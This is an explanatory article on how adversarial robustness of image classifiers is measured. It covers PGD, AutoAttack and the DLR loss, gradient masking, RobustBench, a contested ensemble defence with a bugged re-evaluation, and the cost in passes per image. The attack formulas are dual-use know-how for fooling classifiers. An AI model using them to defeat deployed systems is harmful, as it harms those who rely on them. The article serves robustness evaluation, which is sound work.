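# Measuring adversarial robustness: what robust accuracy costs and what can stand in for it

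## What robust accuracy measures and what it requires

Adversarial robustness is a machine-learning model's ability to keep giving correct answers when someone alters its inputs to make it fail. Researchers study it mostly in image classifiers, programs that score a picture for each class on a fixed list and output the class with the highest score. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) traces the subject to Biggio and colleagues and Szegedy and colleagues, who independently found that alterations too small for a person to notice could change a classifier's answer. An adversarial example is an input changed slightly, within a stated limit, so that the model gets it wrong.

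An adversarial attack can drastically reduce a network's accuracy. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained a small network on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. The network classified 99.2% of the test digits correctly, but only 6.4% after a simple attack on the same digits.

Random testing is a poor way to find such failures. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) point out in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that if a system fails one time in a billion, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing it. Evaluators therefore search for the worst change to each input, and robust accuracy is the share of test inputs the model still gets right. Many people who compare models lack the access, labels and computing time this requires, which is why less demanding substitutes exist.

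### The threat model

A robustness figure is meaningful only with a threat model, which specifies what the attacker may do. Carlini and colleagues divide the threat model into the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

An attacker may want any wrong answer or one particular wrong answer. For a malware detector, usually the only error that matters is classifying a malicious program as harmless.

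The attacker's capabilities are usually defined by a perturbation budget, ε (epsilon), which is the largest change the attacker may make to an input. A norm expresses the size of that change across all the pixels as one number. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel, and the L2 norm is the straight-line length of the whole change. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) describes a public leaderboard that sets the L∞ budget at 8/255 for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and at 4/255 for the larger photographs of ImageNet. On the usual scale of 256 brightness levels, a budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change each pixel by up to eight levels.

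These budgets are small enough that the true label should stay the same. Larger budgets soon stop making sense. Mądry and colleagues point to an earlier paper that reported 70% accuracy at a budget of 0.7, on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1. An attacker who can change every pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any picture into a uniform grey square, so the 70% must be due to a weak attack.

Real attackers do not limit themselves to norm-bounded changes, and Carlini and colleagues concede that this kind of threat model is "highly limited". They defend it by arguing that a model that fails under small norm-bounded changes will almost certainly fail under more realistic ones too. Passing the test is therefore necessary for robustness but far from sufficient.

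An attacker with white-box access can see the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, and so can compute its gradients. An attacker with query access can only send inputs and read outputs. Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming that the attacker knows everything about the defence, as cryptographers do when they publish an algorithm and keep only the key secret. A model that withstands a white-box attacker also withstands one limited to queries, but the reverse is not necessarily true.

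Limiting the attacker's computing power is harder to justify. In the standard example, from *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), finding an adversarial example takes one second against one defence and ten seconds against another, but the two defences are equally robust. This matters to anyone who wants to save money by running a shorter attack.

### Robust accuracy on four points

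Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test inputs that the model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy asks for more. Write f(x) for the class that the model assigns to input x, y for the correct label and δ for a change to the input. Then:

robust accuracy at ε = share of test pairs (x, y) for which f(x + δ) = y for every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The words "for every" make this a worst-case measure, so an input counts as wrong if even one δ causes a misclassification. With ε = 0, the formula gives clean accuracy. Increasing ε can lower the result but never raise it, because the larger region contains the smaller one.

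For example, a linear classifier with weights (2, −1) and no bias gives a point (a, b) the score 2a − b. It answers +1 if the score is positive and −1 if it is negative. If an attacker may move each coordinate by up to 0.1, lowering a by 0.1 reduces the score by 0.2, and raising b by 0.1 reduces it by another 0.1. The attacker can therefore lower the score by at most 0.3, or raise it by at most 0.3 with the opposite changes, so a prediction is safe when the size of its score exceeds 0.3.

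| Point | Label | Score | Correct | Safe | Correct and safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.2) | +1 | 0.8 | yes | yes | yes |
| (0.2, 0.2) | +1 | 0.2 | yes | no | no |
| (−0.3, 0.1) | −1 | −0.7 | yes | yes | yes |
| (0.1, 0.6) | +1 | −0.4 | no | yes | no |

Clean accuracy is 75% and robust accuracy is 50%. Robust accuracy is lower because the attacker moves the point (0.2, 0.2) to (0.1, 0.3), where the score is −0.1 and the answer is wrong.

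No allowed change alters the classifier's answer at the point (0.1, 0.6), but that answer is wrong. The point still counts toward stability, the share of inputs whose predicted class no allowed change alters, which is 75% on these four points. Brau and colleagues stress that a guarantee that a prediction will not change does not show that the prediction is right, which can only be checked with a label.

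Robust accuracy also depends on the attack budget as much as on the model. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) trained one small network on Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale pictures of clothing, in three ways: on clean images only, and on a mix of clean and attacked images at each of two budgets.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.1 | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
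| Clean images only | 91.61% | 0% | 0% |
| With attacks at ε = 0.1 | 86.02% | 72.98% | 8.35% |
| With attacks at ε = 0.2 | 84.43% | 75.26% | 68.24% |

The model with the best clean accuracy is the worst under attack. The two attack-trained models score nearly the same at the smaller budget but differ by 60 points at the larger one, so a comparison that omits the budget is incomplete. These results come from one dataset and one small architecture, so the sizes of the gaps may not carry over.

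### How an attack searches

For a linear classifier a formula gives the worst change. For a neural network there is no such shortcut: Croce and colleagues note that computing exact robust accuracy is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, which means that no known method does it efficiently in general. Evaluators search instead, and the usual search is projected gradient descent (PGD). In the L∞ version that Mądry and colleagues used, it repeats one update:

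xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign( ∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y) ) )

- xₜ is the altered input after t steps. The search starts from the clean input or from a random point in the allowed region around it.
- θ stands for the model's weights and y for the correct label.
- L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's output gets further from the correct label.
- ∇ₓL is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. For each pixel it gives the rate at which the loss rises as that pixel gets brighter.
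- sign keeps only the direction for each pixel, +1 or −1 (or 0 where the gradient is zero).
- α is the step size, the distance each pixel moves in one step.
- Π is the projection. It takes any pixel that has strayed more than ε from its original value and puts it back at the limit.

Each step takes one forward pass through the model to get the loss and one backward pass to get the gradient. After the last step, the evaluator checks whether the model still outputs y. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), an older attack that needs less compute, takes a single step of size ε. It lowered the MNIST network's accuracy from 99.2% to 6.4%. Stronger evaluations take many steps and restart from several random points, and they count an input as robust only if the model still outputs y after every run. Durgule used 20 steps, each a quarter of the budget in size, with three restarts.

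### Why the result is an upper bound

If we run PGD on the point (0.2, 0.2) from the hand example with a step size of 0.025, each step lowers a and raises b by 0.025, because the label is +1 and the loss rises as the score falls. Each step reduces the score by 0.075. The classifier is still right after two steps, when the score is 0.05, but wrong after the third, when the score is −0.025. An evaluator who stopped at two steps would report a robust accuracy of 75%, when the true value is 50%.

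The same thing happens with real networks. Mądry and colleagues attacked one MNIST network, which they had trained to resist attacks, with increasing effort at ε = 0.3:

| Attack | Accuracy that remains |
|---|---|
| None | 98.8% |
| FGSM, one step | 95.6% |
| PGD, 40 steps | 93.2% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 91.8% |
| PGD, 40 steps, 20 restarts | 90.4% |
| PGD, 100 steps, 20 restarts | 89.3% |

The network is the same in every row, and only the search improved. Its true robust accuracy at this budget is at most 89.3%, but these runs cannot show how much lower it is.

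One adversarial example proves that a model is not robust on that input, since anyone can run the model and see the wrong answer. A search that finds no such example doesn't prove the model is robust, because robustness is a claim about every allowed change and the search tried only a few. *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes inferring robustness from a failed search as confusing the failure of a heuristic search with a universal statement. Carlini and colleagues call robustness a "negative goal" because the defender has to show that no attack works.

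The evidence conflicts on how loose the bound is in practice. Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the runs ended at very similar losses, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better, though they allowed that isolated worse points might exist. This was a reasonable conclusion about their own networks, but it did not hold for many later defences. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) ran AutoAttack, their fixed set of four attacks, on more than 50 published models. For 13 of them, robust accuracy was more than 10% lower than the published figure.

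Vora and Samala (2022), in *Scoring Black-Box Models for Adversarial Robustness*, follow common usage in defining robust accuracy as accuracy on the inputs an attack produces, and in calling the model with the higher figure more robust. But a model can score higher because the attack works badly on it, which makes its score a looser upper bound on its worst-case accuracy. Using the same attack on both models does not remove the problem, because one attack can be close to the worst case on one model and far from it on another.

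Proofs can give a lower bound on robust accuracy, which is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and for which a proof shows that no allowed change alters the prediction. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (Maleki, Adibi and colleagues, 2026) reports an MNIST example in which one proof method certified 22% of inputs and a combination of two certified 36%, against an upper bound of 48%. Such bounds rarely settle comparisons of large models, because they are often very loose for networks not trained for certification. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) presents certified networks with one to two billion parameters, but they have a purpose-made architecture and a guarantee in the L2 norm only. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer, the design behind most current large models, with certificates comparable to those of older image networks.

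### Weights, labels and gradient steps

The PGD formula uses the model's parameters θ, the true label y and a step counter t, and each of these is an obstacle for some evaluators. In 2022, Vora and Samala cited these three objections to justify their own score, which needs only queries.

Most attacks need the model's weights. A company choosing between models that vendors sell through an API (an interface that accepts inputs over the internet and returns outputs) cannot compute ∇ₓL, because the vendors keep the weights. Vora and Samala reasonably say that adversarial inputs are hard to find in this situation, but some attacks need only queries. These attacks tend to give looser bounds. Croce and colleagues found that even a leaderboard built on RayS, a leading attack that uses only the predicted class, tended to overestimate robust accuracy.

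Computing robust accuracy requires labels, both in the loss that guides the search and in the final count of correct answers. A team with the model's weights and plenty of computing time still can't compute it on pictures from its own cameras if nobody has recorded what the pictures show. The search can still run with the model's own prediction in place of y, but the count then measures stability. In the four-point example, stability was 75% and robust accuracy was 50%.

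Each adversarial example takes many gradient steps to compute. This matters most to a laboratory that has full access and good labels and wants to compare hundreds of checkpoints, the copies of a model saved at intervals during training. The strongest attack in the MNIST table takes up to 2,000 gradient steps per image, or 4,000 passes through the network, while measuring clean accuracy takes one. A single-step attack would need far less computation, but the reported robust accuracy of that network would then have been 95.6% instead of 89.3%, and the error could differ between checkpoints.

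## Running an attack evaluation that can be trusted

To keep a weak attack from distorting a comparison, an evaluator first writes down the threat model and the budget, runs a strong standard attack, and then looks for signs that the attack failed for technical reasons. If there are such signs, or if the model has an unusual design, the evaluator then builds an attack specifically for that model.

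The first step is to choose the budget, because the gap between two models can depend on it, as in Durgule's experiment, and choosing it after seeing the results can favour one of them. Evaluators usually choose the RobustBench budget, which lets them compare their figures with published ones.

### The four parts of AutoAttack

The usual standard attack is AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein put together so that the evaluator has nothing to tune. Each of its four attacks runs only on the images that the earlier ones failed to break:

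1. APGD on the cross-entropy loss is a version of PGD that sets its own step size. It takes 100 steps from one starting point.
2. Targeted APGD on the DLR loss runs up to nine times per image, each time pushing the model towards a different wrong class. The nine targets are the wrong classes with the highest scores on the clean image.
3. Targeted FAB looks for the smallest change that produces one of these nine classes. It succeeds if that change fits within the budget.
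4. Square Attack tries random changes and keeps those that help. It needs the model's scores but no gradients, and it sends up to 5,000 queries per image.

An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail. Using different kinds of attack helps even when none of them performs badly overall, because two attacks with similar success rates may succeed on different images.

Ordinary PGD uses a fixed step size, and Croce and Hein found that its loss tends to stop rising after a few steps. A large number of steps is therefore no proof of a strong attack. APGD begins with steps of twice the budget, so that it can cross the whole allowed region, and shortens them as it goes. In a run of 100 steps it checks its progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size if either of these conditions holds:

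- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss.
- The step size did not change at the last check, and the best loss has not improved since then.

APGD halves its step size if too few steps raise the loss. Between steps 22 and 41, for example, 14 of the 19 steps would be too few, while 15 would be enough to pass the first test. After halving, the search resumes from the best point so far. With a budget of 8/255, the step size starts at 16/255 and falls to 1/255 after four halvings.

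APGD's step-size rule lowers measured robust accuracy by about one point on average. Across 43 models trained for L∞ robustness, average robust accuracy was 54.84% under the best fixed-step version of PGD on cross-entropy and 54.00% under APGD on the same loss. Switching APGD from cross-entropy to the DLR loss had a much larger effect, lowering the average to 48.53%.

### Why the DLR loss does not depend on scale

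Call the model's outputs for the classes z₁, z₂ and so on, and let pᵢ be the probability that the model gives to class i after the usual conversion (softmax). The cross-entropy loss and its gradient are:

CE = −z_y + log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

∇CE = −(1 − p_y) ∇z_y + Σ_{i≠y} pᵢ ∇zᵢ

When the model is very confident in the correct class, p_y is close to 1 and every other pᵢ is close to 0, so both parts of the gradient shrink towards zero. Multiplying all of a model's outputs by a large constant can make it this confident without changing any of its answers.

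Suppose a model has three classes, its outputs are 2, 1 and 0, and the first class is correct. Then 1 − p_y is about 0.33, and PGD can follow the gradient. If we multiply the outputs by 1,000, the runner-up's probability falls to about e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, which a computer normally stores as zero. The gradient becomes exactly zero and PGD does not move, even though the model still misclassifies the same inputs.

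The difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss avoids this. ("Logits" is the technical name for the outputs z.) Write z₍₁₎ for the highest output and z₍₃₎ for the third highest:

DLR = −( z_y − max_{i≠y} zᵢ ) / ( z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎ )

The numerator is the correct class's output minus the highest output among the other classes. Multiplying all the outputs by a constant doesn't change the loss, because the constant cancels between the numerator and the denominator. In the example, the loss is −1/2 before the multiplication and −1000/2000 after it. The loss is between −1 and 0 when the model is right and positive only when the model is wrong. The targeted version in AutoAttack replaces the highest output among the other classes with the target class's output. It also uses the fourth-highest output, so it needs at least four classes.

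Croce and Hein showed the effect on a CIFAR-10 model that Atzmon and colleagues published in 2019. They ran 100 steps of PGD with the cross-entropy loss on 1,000 test images, first on the original model and then with its outputs divided by 10, 100 and 1,000. On the original model, the gradient was zero for almost every pixel and the attack achieved very little. Dividing the outputs restored the gradients, and the same attack then gave a much more accurate estimate of robust accuracy.

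### What AutoAttack found in 2020

AutoAttack became the standard after Croce and Hein tested it in 2020 on published models from 35 papers. Robust accuracy fell more than 10 points below the published figure in 13 of the 49 results for classifiers without a random component, and more than 30 points below it in 8 of those 13. It also fell by more than 10 points in 7 of the 9 results for randomised classifiers. Only one published figure did not come down, and AutoAttack's result was within 0.03 points of it. The original evaluation of that model had used 180 restarts of 200 steps each.

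The four attacks can give very different robust accuracies for the same model. The table shows the robust accuracy each attack left on four CIFAR-10 models at budgets of about 8/255. Two are the models of Atzmon and colleagues and Mądry and colleagues, and the other two, by Pang and colleagues and by Xiao and colleagues, are from 2020.

| Model | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | FAB | Square | All four | Published |
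|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% | 47.04% |
| Atzmon and colleagues | 79.67% | 41.16% | 40.73% | 47.99% | 40.22% | 43.17% |
| Xiao and colleagues | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% | 52.4% |
| Pang and colleagues | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% | 31.4% |

An evaluator who ran only the cross-entropy attack would rank the model of Pang and colleagues first of the four, although it has no robustness, and the model of Mądry and colleagues, the most robust, third. The DLR attack was the most reliable single attack in the test. It was never more than 12 points behind the best attack, while the cross-entropy attack was up to 89 points behind.

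The share of inflated figures applies to the papers of that period. Many later papers report AutoAttack results themselves, so their errors are more likely to be ones that AutoAttack misses.

### Signs of gradient masking

When a strong attack fails on a weak model, the usual cause is gradient masking, in which the model's gradients are useless to the attack even though adversarial examples exist. Masking may be deliberate or accidental. *MUTEN* (2021) notes that 7 of 9 defence papers at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, relied on it. Masking also distorts low-compute robustness scores that use a model's gradients.

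The simplest test of an attack is to give it a very large budget. At 255/255 the attacker can replace any picture with any other, so robust accuracy has to be zero. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a study of classifiers for voting ballots, reports that an iterative attack with momentum still left one small network with 16% robust accuracy at that budget. Every iterative attack on that network showed gradient masking when it used the cross-entropy loss. Only FGSM reached zero on any of the datasets. Because FGSM takes a single step, it should not beat attacks that take many, so this result also points to masking. The paper's remedy was to refine APGD with other losses, on the ground that running several similar gradient attacks adds little.

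Another sign is that an attack without gradients does better than attacks with them. Gradients give an attack more information, so it should be weaker without them. Croce and colleagues built this test into AutoAttack, which prints a warning if Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient attacks have finished. They took the idea from the model of Xiao and colleagues in the table, on which Square Attack did much better than the other attacks. That model's published robust accuracy was 52.4%. Running Square Attack from 30 random starts instead of one lowered the measured figure from 18.50% to 7.40%.

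Evaluators also check whether more steps or restarts lower the measured robust accuracy. If accuracy is high and they don't lower it, the attack may be stuck, or it may already have found nearly all the adversarial examples that exist. Evaluators can tell which only by running a different kind of attack.

A model can pass all these tests and still mask its gradients to some degree. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) criticises most tests for giving only a yes-or-no answer, and proposes several measures of the amount of masking that need little computation. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) describes severe masking even in models that are differentiable throughout, with no step such as JPEG compression to break the gradient.

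### RobustBench and the models it excludes

RobustBench runs AutoAttack on submitted models and publishes the results. Croce and colleagues require a public paper and a copy of the model for each entry, and they mark results as unverified if the copy is missing. If someone finds a stronger attack on a listed model, the leaderboard shows the lower robust accuracy in a separate column.

The best CIFAR-10 model in the 2020 test had a robust accuracy of 59.53%. The leaderboard's top entry had 66.56% in 2021 and 73.71% by August 2024, which means that the best model in 2024 still failed on about one picture in four. On CIFAR-100, which has similar photographs in 100 classes, the top model had 42.67% in August 2024.

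The leaderboard excludes three kinds of model because no standard attack works reliably on them. Each needs an adaptive attack, which is designed with knowledge of how the particular defence works.

Some models have gradients that are zero almost everywhere, for example because they round their inputs to a few levels. The attacker can keep the rounding in the forward pass and replace it with a smooth approximation in the backward pass, a technique called backward pass differentiable approximation.

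Other models add random noise to each input, so the gradient differs every time. The attacker averages many gradients at the same point, a technique called expectation over transformation. AutoAttack has a mode for random models that does this, and Croce and Hein averaged 20 gradients per step. They left out FAB because it stops at the boundary between two classes, where a little new noise can restore the correct prediction. Randomness also makes robust accuracy ambiguous, since the model can classify the same image correctly on one run and incorrectly on the next.

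The remaining defences solve an optimisation problem for every input before producing an output. Computing gradients through that process is very hard or takes a lot of computation, and attackers usually have to write a loss function by hand.

Standard attacks can succeed against randomized defenses. In *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, an ensemble that chose at random between diverse models resisted ordinary PGD without averaging, but AutoAttack was very effective against it. When the models shared one architecture, even ordinary PGD worked, because one altered image could fool all of them. Evaluators therefore have to run the attack, because they cannot infer the result from the defense's design.

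Adaptive attacks are hard to standardise, and their quality depends on who writes them. Croce and colleagues note that earlier researchers broke many defences that the inventors had already tested with adaptive attacks. The inventor of a defence has little reason to keep looking after the first few attacks fail, so an attack by somebody else is better evidence.

### The multi-scale ensemble defence

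*Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, August 2024) presented a defence that seemed to match the best models without training on attacked images. The defence copies each image at four resolutions, from 32×32 down to 4×4 pixels, adds random noise, shifts and colour changes to the copies, and classifies the whole stack at once. It also combines predictions from small classifiers on the network's intermediate layers, because an attack that fools the last layer leaves most earlier layers nearly unaffected.

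A rule called CrossMax combines the votes. It subtracts each voter's highest score from all that voter's scores, then subtracts each class's highest resulting score from all that class's scores, and takes the third-highest value for each class. A single voter that an attacker has completely fooled therefore cannot decide the result.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan tested the defence with AutoAttack's mode for random models. They reported robust accuracy of 71.88% on CIFAR-10, which would have been third on the leaderboard, and 48.16% on CIFAR-100, which would have been first by about 5 points. They found that attacks on the model produced recognisable features of the target class instead of noise, and took this as support for the idea that such models are robust. After trying variants of CrossMax, they thought it very unlikely that the method was masking gradients by accident.

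The CIFAR-10 result came from 128 images, which gives a margin of error of about ±8 points, so ranking third meant little. On CIFAR-100, the same table lists 37.32% for the second of the two attacks, well below the headline figure and below the accuracy of the leaderboard's best model. The headline figure appears to be the accuracy when the finished attacked images pass through the network again with fresh noise, which gives the model another chance to classify them correctly.

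In November 2024, *Gradient Masking All-at-Once* (Zhang, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2024) reported that the defence was not robust, using an adaptive attack built for the code its inventors had released. The first version of the paper gave a robust accuracy close to zero, but this figure was wrong because of a bug in the attack. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) describes how Fort found the bug.

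The attack ran PGD in up to 20 rounds. Within each round the code correctly limited the change to 8/255, but each new round measured that limit from the previous round's output instead of from the original picture. The total change could therefore grow by 8/255 per round. When Fort reran the code, the change was about 15.8/255 after two rounds and 30.5/255 after four, and 20 rounds could bring it to 160/255. The attackers acknowledged the mistake in December 2024 and corrected their paper. These are the figures, all at the standard budget of 8/255:

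| Evaluation | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Inventors, AutoAttack | 71.88% | 48.16% |
| Re-evaluation, AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| Re-evaluation, best adaptive attack | 10.9% | 13.6% |

The corrected attack still removes most of the claimed robustness. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to gradient masking, and the defence has at least two likely sources of it. The random noise changes the gradient at every step. CrossMax also passes only a few voters' scores on to the final answer, and the selected voters can change during the attack, so a step that helps against one set may not help against the next.

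Fort replies that a stronger version of the model, with votes from all 54 layers, kept more than 20% accuracy on CIFAR-100 under his own adaptive attack within the proper limit. He calls this figure preliminary, and it does not contradict the re-evaluation, which covered a different model and used only 100 images. By either result, the defence has some robustness, but well under half of what AutoAttack suggested and far less than the leading models on RobustBench.

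### When the standard budget says too little

Comparing ordinary models raises a different problem, because a budget of 8/255 reduces the accuracy of nearly all of them to zero. Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025) encountered this floor effect in *Beyond Accuracy*, a study of 326 ImageNet models. They expressed accuracy under attack as a fraction of clean accuracy and combined the results for FGSM and PGD. The resulting scores had a mean of 0.20 and a standard deviation of 0.11. With AutoAttack, the mean fell to 0.04 and the standard deviation to 0.03, since almost every model without adversarial training dropped below 0.1. AutoAttack still separated the adversarially trained models from the others, but it was little use for ranking the others.

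Hesse and colleagues therefore kept FGSM and PGD for their main results. They report that their general conclusions hardly change with AutoAttack, but the rank correlation between the AutoAttack score and the average FGSM and PGD score is only 0.64, where 1 would mean an identical order. Some of the additional spread in the FGSM and PGD scores probably comes from these weaker attacks failing. In one comparison, a recipe that trains networks for 600 passes through the data raised the average FGSM and PGD score from 0.12 to 0.47, close to the 0.52 of adversarially trained models in another comparison. Under AutoAttack, that recipe scored 0.05 and the adversarially trained models scored 0.68. Anyone who used the weaker attacks to choose a robust model could easily have chosen one trained with this recipe.

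If two models both have zero robust accuracy at 8/255, reducing the budget is a better way to compare them than weakening the attack. They may differ a great deal at 1/255, and a strong attack at that budget measures the difference. Plotting the whole curve of robust accuracy against budget is better still. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) recommends this because an attack can do well at one budget and badly at another.

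An attack like FAB, which looks for the smallest change that causes an error, can give the whole curve of robust accuracy against budget in one run. Suppose a model misclassifies one of five test images before any attack, and the smallest changes that make it misclassify the other four are 1, 3, 6 and 12 brightness levels. Its robust accuracy is 80% at a budget of zero, 60% at 2/255, 40% at 4/255 and 20% at 8/255. Cinà and colleagues warn that the area under such a curve depends on clean accuracy, so using it as a single score does not compare models fairly when their clean accuracy differs.

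Other critics think that 8/255 is too large for any model. In *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?*, Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2022) trained a simple detector to recognise attacked images by their frequency patterns. On CIFAR-10, using a random forest (a common statistical classifier) on the images alone, the detector missed none of AutoAttack's images. It missed 43% of those from Carlini–Wagner and 53% from DeepFool, two attacks designed to find the smallest change that fools the network. Since all three attacks fooled the undefended network every time, Lorenz and colleagues conclude that AutoAttack is a poor guide to attacks that would succeed in practice. They add that AutoAttack's changes are even easier to detect in larger images.

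This experiment has two weaknesses. The networks had no adversarial training, so changes much smaller than 8/255 would have fooled them, and AutoAttack does not minimize the size of its changes within the budget. The attacks were also not designed to evade the detector. Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming that the attacker knows about the detector, and such an attacker would try to fool it and the classifier together.

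Croce and colleagues justify RobustBench's perturbation budget on the grounds that the true label stays the same within it. They do not claim that a good score makes a model safe to deploy. Whether a detector could catch the altered picture then matters little, because a person would still recognise what it shows and the classifier should too. I have no objection to defining the test this way, but the argument gives no reason to prefer a budget of 8/255 when choosing a product.

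Fort questions the premise that altering a picture within the attack limit leaves its correct label unchanged. He showed a lecture audience two pictures that his adaptive attack had altered within the 8/255 limit, along with a short list of possible classes. Most of them took a house for a road and the sea for a mountain. This is weak evidence, because he selected the two pictures and restricted the answers, and CIFAR pictures are only 32 pixels wide and often hard to recognise even unaltered. But if the effect is common, some of the errors counted against the most robust models are ones people would make too.

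### Errors in the attack code

The bug in the multi-scale case made the attack too strong, but errors that make an attack too weak are harder to notice because they make the model look more robust. Cinà and colleagues tested 102 attack implementations on nine networks with the same limit on forward and backward passes. For each network, they drew the lowest accuracy curve that any of the attacks achieved and scored every attack by how closely its own curve followed that one. On CIFAR-10, the AdvLib library's version of APGD scored 90.9%, while the ART library's version of nominally the same attack scored 26%. Such gaps often come from small details like the number of restarts or the choice of loss. Some implementations also crashed or mishandled the class labels.

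A few simple checks catch many of these errors. The evaluator can compare every adversarial example with the original image to confirm that no pixel has changed by more than the budget, which would have exposed the 160/255 changes. The evaluator can also check whether the attack is too weak by running it on a public model with a known score. If AutoAttack leaves the CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues with a robust accuracy much higher than 44%, something is wrong with the code or the settings.

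Running a model in 16-bit arithmetic, which many people do to save time and memory, can mask gradients even if the model has none of the unusual features above. In 32-bit arithmetic, the runner-up's probability rounds to zero when the correct class's logit leads by roughly 100. In the common half-precision 16-bit format, a lead of about 17 is enough. With a lead of 20, a cross-entropy attack therefore gets no gradient in half precision but still gets a small one in 32-bit arithmetic.

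The other common 16-bit format, bfloat16, can store much smaller probabilities but rounds more coarsely. Between half and full brightness, it can only represent pixel values 1/256 apart. At a budget of 8/255, APGD's step size after six halvings is a quarter of a brightness level, which is too small to change a bright pixel. The evaluator can avoid both problems by running the attack in 32-bit arithmetic, and can then check the finished examples in the format the deployed model will use, since rounding can also change the predicted class when the top scores are close.

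## How much computation an attack evaluation takes, and how to cut it

AutoAttack can be too slow to run on every model in a comparison. Running times depend on the hardware, so it is easier to count passes, where a pass is one forward or backward run of the model on one input.

### Passes per image

Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir (2024), in *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks*, counted the passes that AutoAttack makes on an image that survives all four of its attacks:

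| Attack | Iterations | Forward passes | Backward passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APGD, cross-entropy | 100 | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Targeted APGD, DLR | 9 × 100 | 900 | 900 | 1,800 |
| Targeted FAB | 9 × 100 | 1,827 | 900 | 2,727 |
| Square Attack | 5,000 | 5,000 | 0 | 5,000 |
| All four | 6,900 | 7,827 | 1,900 | 9,727 |

FAB makes two forward passes and one backward pass per iteration, plus three forward passes for each target. AutoAttack takes about 240 times as many passes as a 20-step PGD run, which takes 40.

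The number of passes predicts running time fairly well. Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, timed three ways of training the same network, which use 2, 5 and 8 passes per batch of images. They took 0.75, 1.85 and 2.94 seconds per batch, or about 0.37 seconds per pass. All three methods mix forward and backward passes, so the timings don't confirm Melamed and colleagues' assumption that the two kinds take equally long. If forward passes are quicker, Square Attack takes less than half of the time, because it uses only forward passes.

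### A bill for 10,000 images

The figure of 9,727 is a worst case, because AutoAttack drops an image once an attack has broken it. Suppose a model classifies 9,000 of 10,000 test images correctly. The first attack breaks 2,500 of them, the second breaks another 500, and the last two break none:

| Attack | Images that enter | Passes per image | Passes in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| APGD, cross-entropy | 9,000 | 200 | 1.8 million |
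| Targeted APGD, DLR | 6,500 | 1,800 | 11.7 million |
| Targeted FAB | 6,000 | 2,727 | 16.4 million |
| Square Attack | 6,000 | 5,000 | 30.0 million |
| All four | | | 59.9 million |

A 20-step PGD run on the same 9,000 images takes 0.36 million passes.

The 6,000 surviving images account for 58.4 million of the 59.9 million passes. Robust models therefore take the most computation to test. If the first attack had broken all 9,000 images, the evaluation would have ended after 1.8 million passes.

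This limits what an evaluator can save by breaking weak images faster. *Revisiting DeepFool* (2023) introduces an attack called SDF, which looks for the smallest change that causes an error, and adds a short run of it before the usual four attacks. This makes the evaluation up to twice as fast and no less reliable, because all four attacks still run on every image SDF fails to break. But in the example above, the images that eventually break take only 1.5 million passes in total, so even an attack that broke them all and needed no computation would save just 2.5%.

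An evaluator who only needs to know which of two models is more robust can sometimes save much more computation. If the other model has already finished AutoAttack with 67% robust accuracy on the same images, the evaluator can stop testing the model in the example after the first attack, because its robust accuracy is already down to 65% and further attacks can only lower it. That first attack takes 1.8 million passes and is enough to rank the two models, but not to measure the gap between them.

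### Choosing better target classes

The larger saving comes from doing less computation on images the model still classifies correctly under attack. AutoAttack's targeted attacks try only nine wrong classes per image because trying every class would take far too long. On ImageNet, running APGD against all 999 wrong classes would take almost 200,000 passes per image.

A high output does not guarantee that a class is easy to reach. The attack of Melamed and colleagues, called MALT, also takes into account how quickly the gap closes as the image changes. Write z for the model's outputs, p for the class it predicts and j for a possible target:

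score of j = ( z_p − z_j ) / ‖ ∇z_p − ∇z_j ‖

The numerator is the gap between the two outputs, and the denominator is the rate at which the best small change to the image closes that gap. A low score means a small change to the image should be enough to reach the class. Suppose the predicted class has an output of 5, class B has 4 and class C has 2. If the gap to B closes at a rate of 0.5 per unit of change, the attacker needs two units to reach it. If the gap to C closes at a rate of 3, one unit is enough. AutoAttack would target B first, while MALT would target C first.

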